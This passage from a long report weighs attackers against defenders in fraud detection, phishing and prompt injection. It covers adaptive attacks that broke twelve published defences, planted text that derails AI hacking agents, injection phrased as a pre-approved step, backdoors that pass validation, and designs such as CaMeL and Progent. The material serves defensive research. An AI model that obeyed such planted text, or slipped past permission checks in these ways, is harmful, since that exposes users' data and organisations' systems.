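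√(3,360 × 0.17 × 0.83) ≈ 22,

so 600 would not look unusual. If the gang kept this up for a month, the bank should notice that its detector had become worse, but a change in customers' habits could have the same effect. When the cardholders complain, the bank learns which payments were fraudulent but not how the thieves chose them.

The lack of known gradient attacks is therefore weak evidence that nobody uses them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says there is still no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to avoid detection, but it bases this on the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues rather than on a new search.

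### From attempts to harm

The counts of résumés, web pages and buttons are counts of attempts. The number of attacks that do harm is

attempts × share that a model reads × share that change its answer × share in which someone acts on that answer.

For résumés, only the first of these is known, and only roughly. For web pages, Khodayari and colleagues also tested how often models followed the planted instructions that the study had found. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate was 8%, for smaller models given a page as plain text. The rate fell to about 1% or less when the page kept its structure. A model that read a million random pages would therefore encounter about eight with planted instructions and probably follow none of them.

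The success rate can be much higher when the instruction suits the task. Search Engine Journal describes experiments by Torrielli and colleagues in which hidden text asking for a favourable review of a scientific paper worked more than 98% of the time on both ChatGPT and Gemini. An opponent in a lawsuit or negotiation can also tailor an instruction to the task and send it directly to the firm whose AI will read it, so an average over the whole web is a very poor guide to that firm's risk.

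People try to manipulate AI systems, mostly by simple means. In hiring, these attempts are common enough that a large employer should expect some. No comparable count exists for fraud detectors, trading agents or contract reviewers. The documented thefts of data and access keys prove that serious intrusions happen, but nobody can calculate their rate without knowing how many went unnoticed or unreported.

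## Does the attacker have the advantage?

Security writers often say that attackers have a built-in advantage. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* (2025) gives the usual reason: an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. Other common arguments are that the attacker moves after the defender, can reuse a successful attack on many targets, and needs few resources for each attempt. How well each argument holds depends on whether the attacker is, for example, a card thief, a phisher or a lawyer who hides text in a petition.

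The research literature probably makes attackers look stronger than they are. An attack paper needs to break only one system, while a defence paper has to show that its method works against many attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, counted 644 papers on attacks and 518 on defences in the bibliographies of 16 reviews of AI security. In other surveys, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to one on average. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under conditions that favour the attacker, and that companies rarely publish the defences they use.

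### Succeeding once

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts. One success may be enough to steal a valuable document from a law firm. But a thief who gets one stolen card past a bank's fraud detector makes money from only that card and has to start again with the next, so his success rate matters much more than whether he ever succeeds.

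An intruder in a company's network often has to take several steps, and the defender may need to notice only one of them. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of going unnoticed, the intruder completes all five unnoticed only 33% of the time. Companies can improve their chances with decoys, such as fake passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, but they still have to react in time. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), written for Tracebit, a company that sells decoys, reports that the best AI hacking agents took a critical action within 14 minutes on average, and that decoys gave the defender about eight minutes' warning.

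*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacked the other's systems and defended its own. The agents' success at breaking in did not differ significantly from their success at defending a system while keeping it running. This counts against the idea that attackers always win, though a small experiment can miss a real difference.

### Moving second and reusing what works

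A company has to release its detector before anyone can attack it, so the attacker can study the finished product, as the researchers who bypassed Cylance's did. Adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, have broken many published defences. But the defender can then respond. Cylance soon issued a patch, and a bank can freeze a card after approving a payment.

Growth in the number of possible attacks doesn't by itself give attackers the advantage, because a defender can tolerate any number of possible attacks if each costs the attacker more than it brings in. *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience* infers a lasting advantage for attackers from that growth, describing malware detection as an endless cycle of detection, evasion and retraining.

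Reuse helps an attacker most when many institutions run the same product, as Cylance's customers did. Reuse is less reliable between different models. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (2026) prepared malware evasions on a neural network and tried them on a random forest. The one-step fast gradient sign method worked better on the forest than a stronger attack that takes many small steps. The paper attributes this to the stronger attack having adapted too closely to the neural network. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) transferred attacks between classifiers of network traffic and found that discarding invalid inputs reduced the attacks' severity by up to 52%, although one attack became more severe.

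Defenders can reuse what they learn, too. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), the trade body returned nearly 2.8 million stolen card numbers in 2025 to the issuing banks so that they could protect their customers.

### Four phishing detectors with the same weakness

*Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection* (Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a phisher could get past a detector. It used a public dataset of 11,055 websites, 4,898 of them phishing sites. The dataset scores each site on 30 features, with −1 for suspicious, 0 for neutral and +1 for legitimate.

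The researchers trained a logistic regression, a random forest and two versions of gradient-boosted trees, a method in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. On sites kept out of training, the models' AUROC was between 0.979 and 0.995, where 1 is a perfect score.

Allagan and colleagues then put a price on every change a phisher might make:

| What the phisher changes | Cost from −1 to 0 | Cost from −1 to +1 |
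|---|---|---|
| The page itself, such as its links or security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| The length of the domain registration, or the site's listing on Google | 3 | 6 |
| The site's age, traffic or reputation | 4 | 8 |

A change that takes up to a day counts as one unit, and one that takes several weeks counts as four. Few phishers can wait several weeks, since earlier research found that 95% of phishing campaigns ended within 72 hours. The simulated phisher knows roughly which features the detector uses but can't see inside it, and can only make suspicious features look more legitimate.

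A search program took 300 phishing sites that all four models had caught and tried combinations of changes to each, in increasing order of cost, until the model being tested accepted the site as legitimate. The median cost was 2 units for every model, including the most accurate. Between 82% and 96% of the edits were to three of the 30 features. For one of the boosted models, these were where the page's links led, how its forms handled what visitors typed, and the state of its security certificate, which a phisher can get free.

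The study also proves a proposition about a "cost floor". Let c be the lowest cost of any possible change, and suppose that a share α of the phishing sites a model catches could get past it with one change at that cost. Then at least a share α of the caught sites have a minimum evasion cost of c or less, because each site that could get past the model this way can do so at cost c. If α is at least one half, the median minimum evasion cost is also at most c.

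The proposition is correct but explains less than the paper suggests. In the main experiment c was 1 and α was 31%, so the proposition implies that about a third of the sites could get through for 1 unit, but it doesn't explain why the median was 2. The value of α also depends on the model. A detector that never changed its verdict because of a single 1-unit change would have an α of zero, so the proposition doesn't rule out a better model that uses the same features. Four different models had the same median, but this is an experimental finding, not a theorem.

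Better features helped only when they removed the easy ways to evade detection. Allagan and colleagues reduced the features to eight, most of them hard to change, and assumed that a phisher could not make a site's age or traffic look fully legitimate in time. The three tree-based models then stopped 17% to 19% of the sites against any changes a phisher could make within a budget of 18 units. The other sites still got through at a median cost of 2 units, because the eight features included the certificate, which is easy to change. The models' accuracy on unaltered sites fell from at least 95% to about 90%. Logistic regression also lost accuracy but did not gain this protection.

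Limiting the number of queries did little to stop phishers. Even a limit of 50 queries per site raised the share of sites that a phisher could not get through for 2 units by at most eight percentage points.

The dataset dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as how closely a page resembles a well-known brand's. The researchers also chose the costs themselves. When they doubled the cost of changing the page, the median cost doubled from 2 to 4, so these figures are meaningful only relative to the other costs. The search altered lists of features, and the researchers did not build working phishing pages to match. Still, a phisher can fix a certificate faster than a site's age, so a detector that gives too much weight to the certificate will be easy to evade, however well it scores in ordinary tests.

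### What an attempt costs and earns

A card thief has to buy each card. Suppose a stolen card costs €20 and a successful fraud brings in €200. If p is the chance of success, his expected profit per attempt is

200p − 20.

Fraud is profitable whenever p, the thief's chance of success, is above 10%. In the laboratory, FRAUD-RLA got 28% of its payments past a random forest. At that rate, the detector stops 72% of attempts, but the thief can still expect a profit of €36 per card. The bank would have to stop at least 90% of attempts to remove the profit.

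Real cards seem to be cheaper. NordVPN, which sells security products, found in *Up for grabs* that sellers were asking about $8 each for most European cards in May 2025. Payments Industry Intelligence's *Stolen payment cards become low-cost commodity* gives a more recent median of about £9 for UK cards. According to UK Finance, the average loss when someone used stolen card details remotely was £132 in 2025. If the thief kept all of that, he would need to succeed with only about 7% of £9 cards to break even. In practice he has to turn goods into cash, probably at a discount, and some of the cards won't work.

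UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025. If the same share applied to the number of attempts, the thief would succeed 30% of the time and make about £31 per card before these other costs. The longer record suggests that banks have limited what thieves take without driving them away:

| UK card fraud | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount prevented | £986 million | £1,333 million |
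| Amount lost | £618 million | £595 million |
| Cards defrauded | 1.8 million | 3.8 million |
| Average loss when thieves used card details remotely | £300 | £132 |

Over the same period, fraud as a share of card spending fell by about a third. UK Finance credits one-time passcodes and similar checks with reducing the average loss, but thieves responded by defrauding more cards.

### The price of catching more

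In the invented example, the bank could remove the attacker's profit by catching 90% of fraud, but it would also have to flag more honest payments. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds. If the bank catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments, it gets 900 true alerts and 9,990 false ones, or about 11 false alarms for each fraud it catches.

A more lenient setting might have 72% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%, giving 720 true alerts and 999 false ones. Moving to the stricter setting would catch another 180 frauds, worth €36,000 at €200 each, but add about 9,000 false alarms. The change pays for itself only if a false alarm costs the bank less than €4, and a phone call to the customer could easily cost more.

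Fraud is also rarer than in this example. The European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* puts it at roughly 150 in every million card payments. At that rate, the stricter setting would catch only 27 more frauds and would save money only if each false alarm cost less than 60 cents. This calculation leaves out deterrence. Some thieves may give up if fraud stops paying, though others may just move to a more lenient bank.

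A bank can reduce the harm from false alarms by asking the customer for a passcode or fingerprint instead of refusing the payment. The EBA and ECB found that the card fraud rate was about 17 times higher for payments outside the European Economic Area, where such checks may not be required, than for domestic ones. Payments outside the area are probably riskier for other reasons too, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checks.

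Some thieves get round these checks by persuading the victim to reveal a passcode or make the payment. UK losses from payments that victims were tricked into making rose by 19% to £576 million in 2025, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5% to £703 million. UK Finance notes that some of these scams began in earlier years. Even so, a better fraud detector can lead criminals to target the customer, who may be easier to deceive.

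### How a defender can make attacks unprofitable

A bank can rely on features that a thief can't see, such as the cardholder's past spending, or can't change. Features that attackers couldn't change protected the card-payment model in the FraudBench tests by Zeng and colleagues. Such features can help even when attackers know about them. For example, phishers know that detectors check a site's age, but they can't alter it.

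A bank also penalises failed attempts by blocking cards. Thieves partly avoid this by testing cards with tiny payments before they spend more. According to NordVPN, they often use bots for this, and sometimes send the payments to merchants they have set up themselves. A tiny payment shows that a card works, but not that a large purchase will get through. The bank can also detect a burst of such payments.

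Delaying a payment or a delivery gives the cardholder time to notice the fraud. If a delay stopped half of the frauds that got past the detector, the invented thief's success rate would fall from 28% to 14%, and his expected profit from €36 to €8. Honest customers would have to wait too, so the bank can delay only a small share of payments.

Retraining works best against an attack that criminals use often, because the bank collects many confirmed examples of it. A thief who uses a new method sparingly gives the bank fewer examples but also earns less.

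Legal penalties do little to deter anonymous fraudsters. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025* shows roughly one fraud offence ending in a charge or summons for every 220 recorded (5,530 against about 1.23 million). Some of those charges were for offences in earlier years, and the figures may leave out cases that other agencies investigated. The BBC's *Fraud victims 'are being failed' by justice system* gives a wider count, but it still shows fewer than 13,000 prosecutions for 1.2 million recorded cases, or about 1%. Many fraudsters work anonymously or from abroad, whereas a lawyer who files a petition has to sign it, so the Parauapebas judge knew whom to fine.

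### Planted text against AI hackers

An AI agent that criminals use to break into a network may obey text that someone else has planted, just as a law firm's AI contract reviewer may. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) tested this in an imitation of a company's cloud account, with about 300 resources and ten possible routes of attack. The researchers gave agents running five different models a login with few permissions and told them to do as much as they could without destroying anything.

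In some runs, the researchers added a decoy password entry containing a short text meant to set off the model's own safety guardrails. Malware authors had already used this trick to stop AI scanners from reading their code. Text about dangerous biology stopped the leading Western models, while text about politically sensitive subjects often stopped the Chinese ones. Over 152 runs, the results were:

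| What the agent achieved | Without planted text | With planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Full control of the account | 57% | 5% |
| Full control and a lasting foothold | 36% | 1% |
| At least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |

The runs without planted text also had no decoy, so the comparison doesn't strictly isolate the effect of the text. In Tracebit's earlier tests, though, agents usually kept working after touching an ordinary decoy.

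A larger follow-up, Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), used ordinary decoys in every run and added nine kinds of deception, separately and together, in 773 tests across seven models. With all nine in place, the share of runs in which an agent reached any of its objectives fell from 99% to 19%, and average spending on the model per objective rose from $1.33 to $31.10. One of the deceptions used information injection for defence, in the form of a fake security report that described the real targets as traps. With four of the models, the fake report cut successful runs from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40.

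The fall in successful attacks matters more than the attacker's bill, since $31 would hardly deter a criminal who wants a company's data. But that fall was uneven. OpenAI's Astra still reached an objective in 8 of 10 runs with all nine deceptions, although it took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit says it has found more capable models harder to deceive.

Tracebit sells this kind of protection, but academic researchers have also found promise in the idea. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky at Ben Gurion University, presents defences that misdirect attacking agents or trap them in loops. Schneier points out that text meant to set off guardrails works only on models that have them, and expects more attackers to run models without any. False reports and dead ends don't depend on guardrails, so they may remain useful for longer. A company also has to make sure that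 its planted text doesn't stop its own AI agents.

### When each side gains

Attackers do best when they can practise in private, can easily change the features that give them away, and cannot be traced. Many phishers and malware authors can do all this. A card thief is worse off because every test uses up a card, but at current prices he can still make money against a detector that stops most of his attempts. A lawyer or a listed company can take its time studying the target and choose exactly what document to send, but is identifiable and could lose a licence or reputation.

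AI reduces the time and money that many attacks take. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that companies have relied on several layers of protection because no attacker could afford to work through all of them at every target. An AI agent can probe thousands of targets at almost no extra cost. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives the example of false reports of software flaws, which a language model can write in seconds and an expert may need hours or days to check.

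Defenders can use the same technology to find and fix their own flaws, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain which side benefits more. The answer may depend on how much each side invests. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes a 2019 analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. This is probably because a defender who searches hard enough eventually finds most of the flaws an attacker could find. That reasoning applies better to ordinary software than to language models, because there is no complete list of the sentences that might mislead a model.

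The result also assumes that the defender invests at all. A large bank can pay for investigators, retraining and shared data on stolen cards. A small law firm that installs an AI contract reviewer but has nobody to monitor it may never reach the point where more spending favours the defender.

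## Which defences work, and how should they be tested?

A defence against card thieves can cost a bank money even when no thief is attacking, because it may miss more ordinary fraud or refuse more honest customers. Thieves will also change their methods once they meet it. A fair test must therefore count the losses both with and without an attack, and let the attacker adapt to the defence.

### Training on attacks

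The most direct way to prepare a model for altered inputs is to train it on them. This is called adversarial training, and its builders look for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over x* ∈ F(x) of J(θ, x*, y) ],

where J is the training loss, F(x) is the set of inputs an attacker could really produce from x, and the average runs over the training examples. The inner part plays the attacker, searching for the change that hurts the model most. The outer part is ordinary training on the results. The worst change depends on the model, so the builders have to repeat the search as the model improves.

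In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tried this at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. A thief changes the details of a payment, but the detector's inputs are features calculated from those details. If 1,200 has been spent on a card in the past hour, including a payment of 100, cutting that payment to 50 must also cut the hourly total to 1,150. The researchers' software updated the other features to match each change, estimating where an exact calculation would have taken too long.

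They also interviewed fraud experts and used their answers to price each change on a scale where making every change costs 100:

| What the thief changes | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the internet address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of the payment, by up to a week | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| Card, keeping features such as its brand | 33 |
| Card and all its features | 49 |

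The data covered about 34 million online payments, 1.2% of them fraudulent. Before adversarial training, the detector had a recall of 58% at a false positive rate of 1%. The bank profile by Mestre and colleagues has a much higher recall (83%) at a much lower false positive rate (about 0.03%), so it may be optimistic.

In each round of training, a program altered 5% of the frauds to lower their scores as far as a fixed budget allowed, and the detector then learned from the altered versions. Performance here means recall averaged over false positive rates up to 1%. Moderate attacks cut the original detector's performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones made it no better than guessing. The retrained detectors avoided most of this damage but did 4% to 7% worse on unaltered payments.

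A detector trained on cheap changes resisted those changes better than one trained on changes that included new cards, so a bank has to decide which kind of thief to prepare for. The final test used the same list of changes as the training, so it gives little evidence of how well the detector would resist a thief who thinks of something else. In the study by McFadden and colleagues, retrained malware detectors did worse when the attacker had code fragments the detectors had never seen.

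### Guarantees and one-way rules

A test covers only the attacks that someone tried, whereas certified robustness is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the model's decision. The invented fraud formula from earlier allows a simple proof of this kind. The €900 payment at night to a new merchant scored z = 3.1, and each euro taken off the amount lowers z by 0.004. If the merchant and the time stay the same, any cut of less than €775 leaves z above 0, so it cannot get the payment through.

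For a deep network, software has to calculate limits on the output over a whole range of inputs at once, which is much harder. Randomised smoothing instead runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. If that answer leads by a wide enough margin, no change to the input below a certain size can alter it. Because the method relies on sampling, there is a small, known chance that this guarantee is wrong.

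A robustness proof covers only the input changes it specifies. For example, a guarantee about a single €900 payment does not cover a thief who waits until morning and makes three payments of €300 instead. Certificates suit images better than payments, because a limit on the size of a change is more meaningful when every input is a pixel.

A developer can get another kind of guarantee by forbidding the score to fall when the evidence becomes more suspicious. If x′ is at least as suspicious as x on every feature, the model must satisfy

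f(x′) ≥ f(x).

Common software for building decision trees offers one-way rules as a setting. The malware detector with no negative weights, described earlier, is a simple example of such a rule. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) note that the Cylance bypass was a rediscovery of an old attack on spam filters, for which researchers had already published defences. The defences they cite include a malware detector with a one-way rule.

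Such a rule can cause more false alarms and may be wrong. Thieves test stolen cards with tiny payments, for example, so a bank would be wrong to assume that a larger payment is always more suspicious. The rule also doesn't stop an attacker who removes suspicious evidence, as a thief does by lowering the amount.

### Evidence that is expensive to fake

Feedzai's price list suggests giving the most weight to the features that cost a thief the most to change. Disguising his internet address costs him almost nothing, whereas a new card costs at least 33 points. But a card's history protects the bank only while the thief keeps using that card, because the count of recent payments goes back to one when he switches.

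*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injection, likewise argues that defences for language models tend to survive adaptive attacks when they rely on something the attacker can't easily manipulate, such as a record of where a piece of text came from.

Adding features that are hard for attackers to change isn't enough if an easily changed one can outweigh them, as the website's security certificate did in the phishing study with the "cost floor". A bank can check for this without any attack software. It takes the frauds its detector caught, sets every easily changed feature to the value that looks most legitimate, recalculates whatever depends on those features, and counts how many of the frauds the detector still catches. A large drop means the hard-to-change features contribute less than they seem to.

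### Protecting the training data

Raff and colleagues recommend that an institution digitally sign each training example together with its label. If anyone later alters either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker must then corrupt the example before it arrives or get a job labelling the data. Both routes affect only new examples, so the institution can go back to the older ones.

Signatures would not have stopped the accomplices who made genuine €700 payments to raise the invented bank's threshold. Records of who made each payment still help afterwards, because a bank that identifies the accomplices can find all their payments and retrain its model without that data. Similarly, a law firm that records who added each file to its document store, and when, can find and remove an attacker's files.

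How long a bank waits for complaints before it trains on a payment greatly affects how accurate its labels are. Suppose half of defrauded cardholders complain within a week and 95% within two months. A bank that trains on week-old payments will label half of its missed frauds as honest, while one that waits two months will mislabel 5%. The second bank will adapt more slowly unless it also trains on recently investigated alerts, as in the system that Carcillo and colleagues studied.

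Raff and colleagues also recommend checking a random sample of the model's decisions. If reviewers check n decisions and find no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 3/n. This is useful where attacks are common, as with hidden text in job applications, but it works badly for card fraud. Finding no attacks in a sample of 1,000 payments would show only that attacks were probably below 0.3%, which at the profiled bank means up to 12,600 a day, several times its total fraud. Such a bank would do better to use some of its checks on new or unusual patterns that scored just below the threshold.

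Before replacing a model, an institution should compare the old and new versions on the same trusted examples, using only examples that neither has learned from. Suppose a bank's old model catches 830 of 1,000 confirmed frauds and the new one catches 800. The bank can compare the models fraud by fraud. If the new model misses 45 that the old one caught, and catches 15 that the old one missed, chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. If the models had been tested on two separate samples, a gap of 30 could easily be chance. Using the same frauds for both models also rules out a change in thieves' methods as the cause.

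A model with a backdoor would pass this test, because the trusted examples almost certainly don't contain the trigger. If the bank later discovers the backdoor, it needs an earlier model to go back to and the data used to train that model. The old model will be out of date, but it can run while the bank retrains on data from before the attack.

### Twelve defences that failed

Developers have tried to stop prompt injection by wording the prompt more carefully, training the model to resist, or running a detector over the text first. Researchers reported attack success rates near zero for many published defences of these kinds, but they had usually tested them on a fixed collection of old attacks, which does not show how well the defences would stop new ones.

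In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. They bypassed all 12, with success rates above 90% against most. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, rather than prompt injection.

The automated attacks came from a program that proposed several attacks, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best to write the next batch. Two defences relied on wording. One marked off parts of the prompt with special symbols, and the other repeated the user's request after the untrusted text. The success rate was as low as 1% for a standard set of old attacks, but above 95% against both defences for the automated ones.

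Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent attempts the same action both times, planted text probably caused it. The attack loop succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

As a group, people did even better than the automated attacks. More than 500 took part in an online competition, and on a subset of the tasks they collectively succeeded every time, while one of the automated attacks succeeded 69% of the time. This compares a crowd with a single automated attack, so it doesn't show that the average contestant was better.

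Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and many attempts. Their results show that these defences can't be relied on against a determined attacker, but not how often they would fail against a job applicant who copies a sentence from the internet. The opposing side in a contract negotiation may get only one attempt and never learn how the other firm's software responded. The researchers still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Several of the eleven detectors tested on contracts flagged most of the honest ones, but a law firm might reasonably use a detector for this purpose if it can find one that doesn't.

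Attacks succeed much more often when the attacker can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* cites tests in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the figure for a hundred attempts would be about 99%, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. Newer Claude models have done better, as in the later test where all 720 attempts failed.

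### A defence that stops everything

Tests of a defence should measure how well the system still does its job as well as how often attacks succeed, because an AI contract reviewer that refuses to read contracts would have an attack success rate of zero. *MINE* (2026) presents a method that cuts suspicious passages out of a document, and tests it and several rivals against an attacker who knows how the method works. Two of the rivals, one of them MELON, kept the attack success rate low, but the model then answered only 6.2% and 9.8% of questions correctly because the defences had removed the text it needed.

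The same paper reports that its own method stayed both safe and useful, but this is weaker evidence because the method's developers also designed the attack. Even so, the rival methods' failures are a good reason to distrust any attack success rate reported without a measure of how well the system still does its job.

### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Security engineers can instead limit what a deceived model is able to do. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this because the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters play on people. Such an attack may read like a message about an ordinary office task, so to catch it a filter would have to detect a false claim, often without the information needed to check it.

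OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service employee who can grant refunds. The company expects some customers to lie, so ordinary software caps what the employee can pay out. If an agent can refund at most €2,000 a day in total, an attacker who controls it completely can't take more than that. The cap holds however persuasive the attacker is, because the software that enforces it doesn't read the messages. (The rule that froze trading agents' orders after a sudden fall in prices worked in the same way.)

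Companies can also limit how data can leave. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outside address, separate software either shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an AI attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets and learned from its failures. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in the surrounding software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of filter is well suited to protecting a password, because the company knows exactly what to look for, but it would be of little use against a slanted summary of a contract.

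### Keeping the plan away from the document

CaMeL, a design that researchers including several at Google published in 2025, separates the model that decides what to do from the one that reads untrusted text. Suppose a lawyer asks an assistant to summarise a contract's indemnity clause and email the summary to a client. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a planning model sees only the lawyer's request and writes a short program for the task. Ordinary software runs that program. A second model reads the contract and writes the summary, but can't use tools.

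An instruction hidden in the contract can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never receives it. The software also labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it. Before sending the email, it checks those labels against fixed rules, such as a rule that the address must come from the lawyer, not the contract.

On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with no successful attack of the kind it was designed to stop, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes it more expensive. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts the loss of usefulness will shrink as models get better at planning.

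The hidden text can still influence the summary. If the contract falsely claims that both sides' lawyers have already approved the indemnity clause, the second model may repeat the claim, and the email will still go to the right client with the false claim in it. CaMeL's developers say it isn't meant to prevent this kind of harm. They also showed that an attacker could leak some data indirectly, for example by making the program fail only if a secret has a certain value.

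*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a more basic limit, which is that some tasks can't be planned in advance because the steps are in the untrusted text. For example, if a lawyer asks the assistant to complete everything on the other side's closing checklist, the assistant has to follow instructions written by the other side.

Designers usually deal with such tasks by asking the user to approve each step. But people approve too readily, like the developers who let a coding agent run a plainly dangerous command. Confirmation works better when it is rare and independent of the model. For instance, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file before paying an invoice to a new account. An employee who relies on the model's own summary has no independent check, because an attacker who has manipulated the model can control the summary too.

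### Have these designs faced a real attacker?

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses* warns that researchers tested most of these designs on fixed sets of attacks, the method that had made the 12 broken defences look strong. Its authors, who work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools for agents, ran their own adaptive test on Progent. Progent checks every action an agent attempts against a list of permissions. The agent in the test used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

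| | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| User's tasks completed | 45.2% | 27.1% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack targeted Progent's weakest part, the language model that updates the permissions as the agent works. The attack text described the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved. This wording may have made the text less forceful, so that the agent itself ignored it more often. The researchers acknowledge that the low figure could therefore reflect a poor attack as much as a good defence.

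The averages also include office tasks on which no attack succeeded even without a defence. On the other two sets of tasks, banking and workplace messaging, Progent cut the attack success rate from about 39% to 6%. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to the model and stopped the agent from finishing many legitimate tasks. Nobody has yet attacked these designs as hard as Nasr and colleagues attacked the earlier ones. There is good reason to expect them to hold up better, because an attacker has to achieve his goal using only permitted actions. But this depends on the permissions being narrow enough, and a list that lets an AI contract reviewer email anyone does not make it safer.

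### A test plan for the fraud detector

Zeng and colleagues note that researchers have validated many financial defences only on simplified benchmarks. A bank can run a better test on its own records. For example, the bank profiled by Mestre and colleagues could use its records to help decide whether to replace its detector with an adversarially trained one.

A test of a fraud detector should start with confirmed frauds from a later period than the training data. The testers may change only what a thief could change, such as the amount, the time, the merchant and the internet address. After every change, software should recalculate the features from the payment's raw details, so that three small payments also raise the hourly count. Investigators should review a sample of the results and reject any that a thief could not carry out or would not bother with.

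The test should then set the attacker's budget, such as the number of attempts allowed. One version might allow five attempts per card, block the card after two refusals, and give only an approval or refusal as feedback. Another should give the testers full knowledge of the detector, to find the worst case. Both should include random changes as a comparison, because if these do nearly as well as the best attack, a thief needs no skill to evade the detector. In Feedzai's experiments, random search beat two of the more sophisticated methods at most budgets.

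Testers should design their attacks against a new detector after seeing how it works, and include at least one kind of change that was not in its training data. Reusing attacks that worked on the old detector would make the new one look more robust than it is.

The test sample has to be large enough to measure both recall and the false positive rate. With 1,000 frauds, the margin of error on a recall of 50% is about three percentage points. Measuring the false positive rate takes far more data because the rate is so low. Ten thousand honest payments would produce about three false alarms, which is too few to tell one detector from another. A million would produce about 270, give or take 30.

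Suppose the results, with both thresholds set to give the same number of false alarms, are:

| | Current detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, ordinary fraud | 83% | 79% |
| Recall, altered fraud | 50% | 72% |
| Caught frauds that get through once altered | 40% | 9% |

These figures are invented, though the loss of four points on ordinary fraud is in line with Feedzai's experience. If thieves alter a share s of the frauds, then

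daily loss = number of frauds × loss per missed fraud × [(1 − s) × ordinary miss rate + s × miss rate under attack].

With 3,360 frauds a day and €200 lost on each miss, the bank would lose:

| Share of frauds altered | Current detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | €114,000 | €141,000 |
| 15% | €148,000 | €148,000 |
| 50% | €225,000 | €165,000 |

The new detector is worth having only if thieves alter more than about 15% of frauds in this way. The bank doesn't know that share and needs to estimate it. Comparing only the attack success rates, 40% against 9%, would have favoured the new detector regardless of the share. If the detectors had also differed in their false alarms, the bank would have had to include the cost of those in the comparison.

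The test should also run through several rounds of retraining, once with the thief's successful payments in the training data and once without them. The difference between the two runs is the damage done by poisoning, which the Milan experiments could not separate from the rest of the thief's gains.

### Should a company secure everything else first?

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies don't need a robust model and should secure the system around it. (Raff and Benaroch also worked on the study of manipulated company accounts.) They support this with a break-even calculation. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of all its predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy that a robust model gives up. If every error costs the same and every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, the robust model is worth having when

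z < pA.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and attacks make up 1% of predictions, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. It can add no more than about one ordinary error for each attack it stops. This threshold ignores the cost of training the robust model, which according to the paper can easily be 100 times that of the ordinary model.

The assumption of equal costs does much of the work. If a successful attack costs r times as much as an ordinary error, the limit becomes

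z < rpA / (1 − p + rp).

With r = 10, the robust model could be 8.7 percentage points less accurate and still be the better choice. The paper acknowledges that attacks may do far more damage than other errors, and lists banks, governments and companies that supply models to many customers as exceptions. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for a fraud detector, since one that approved every payment at the profiled bank would be 99.92% accurate.

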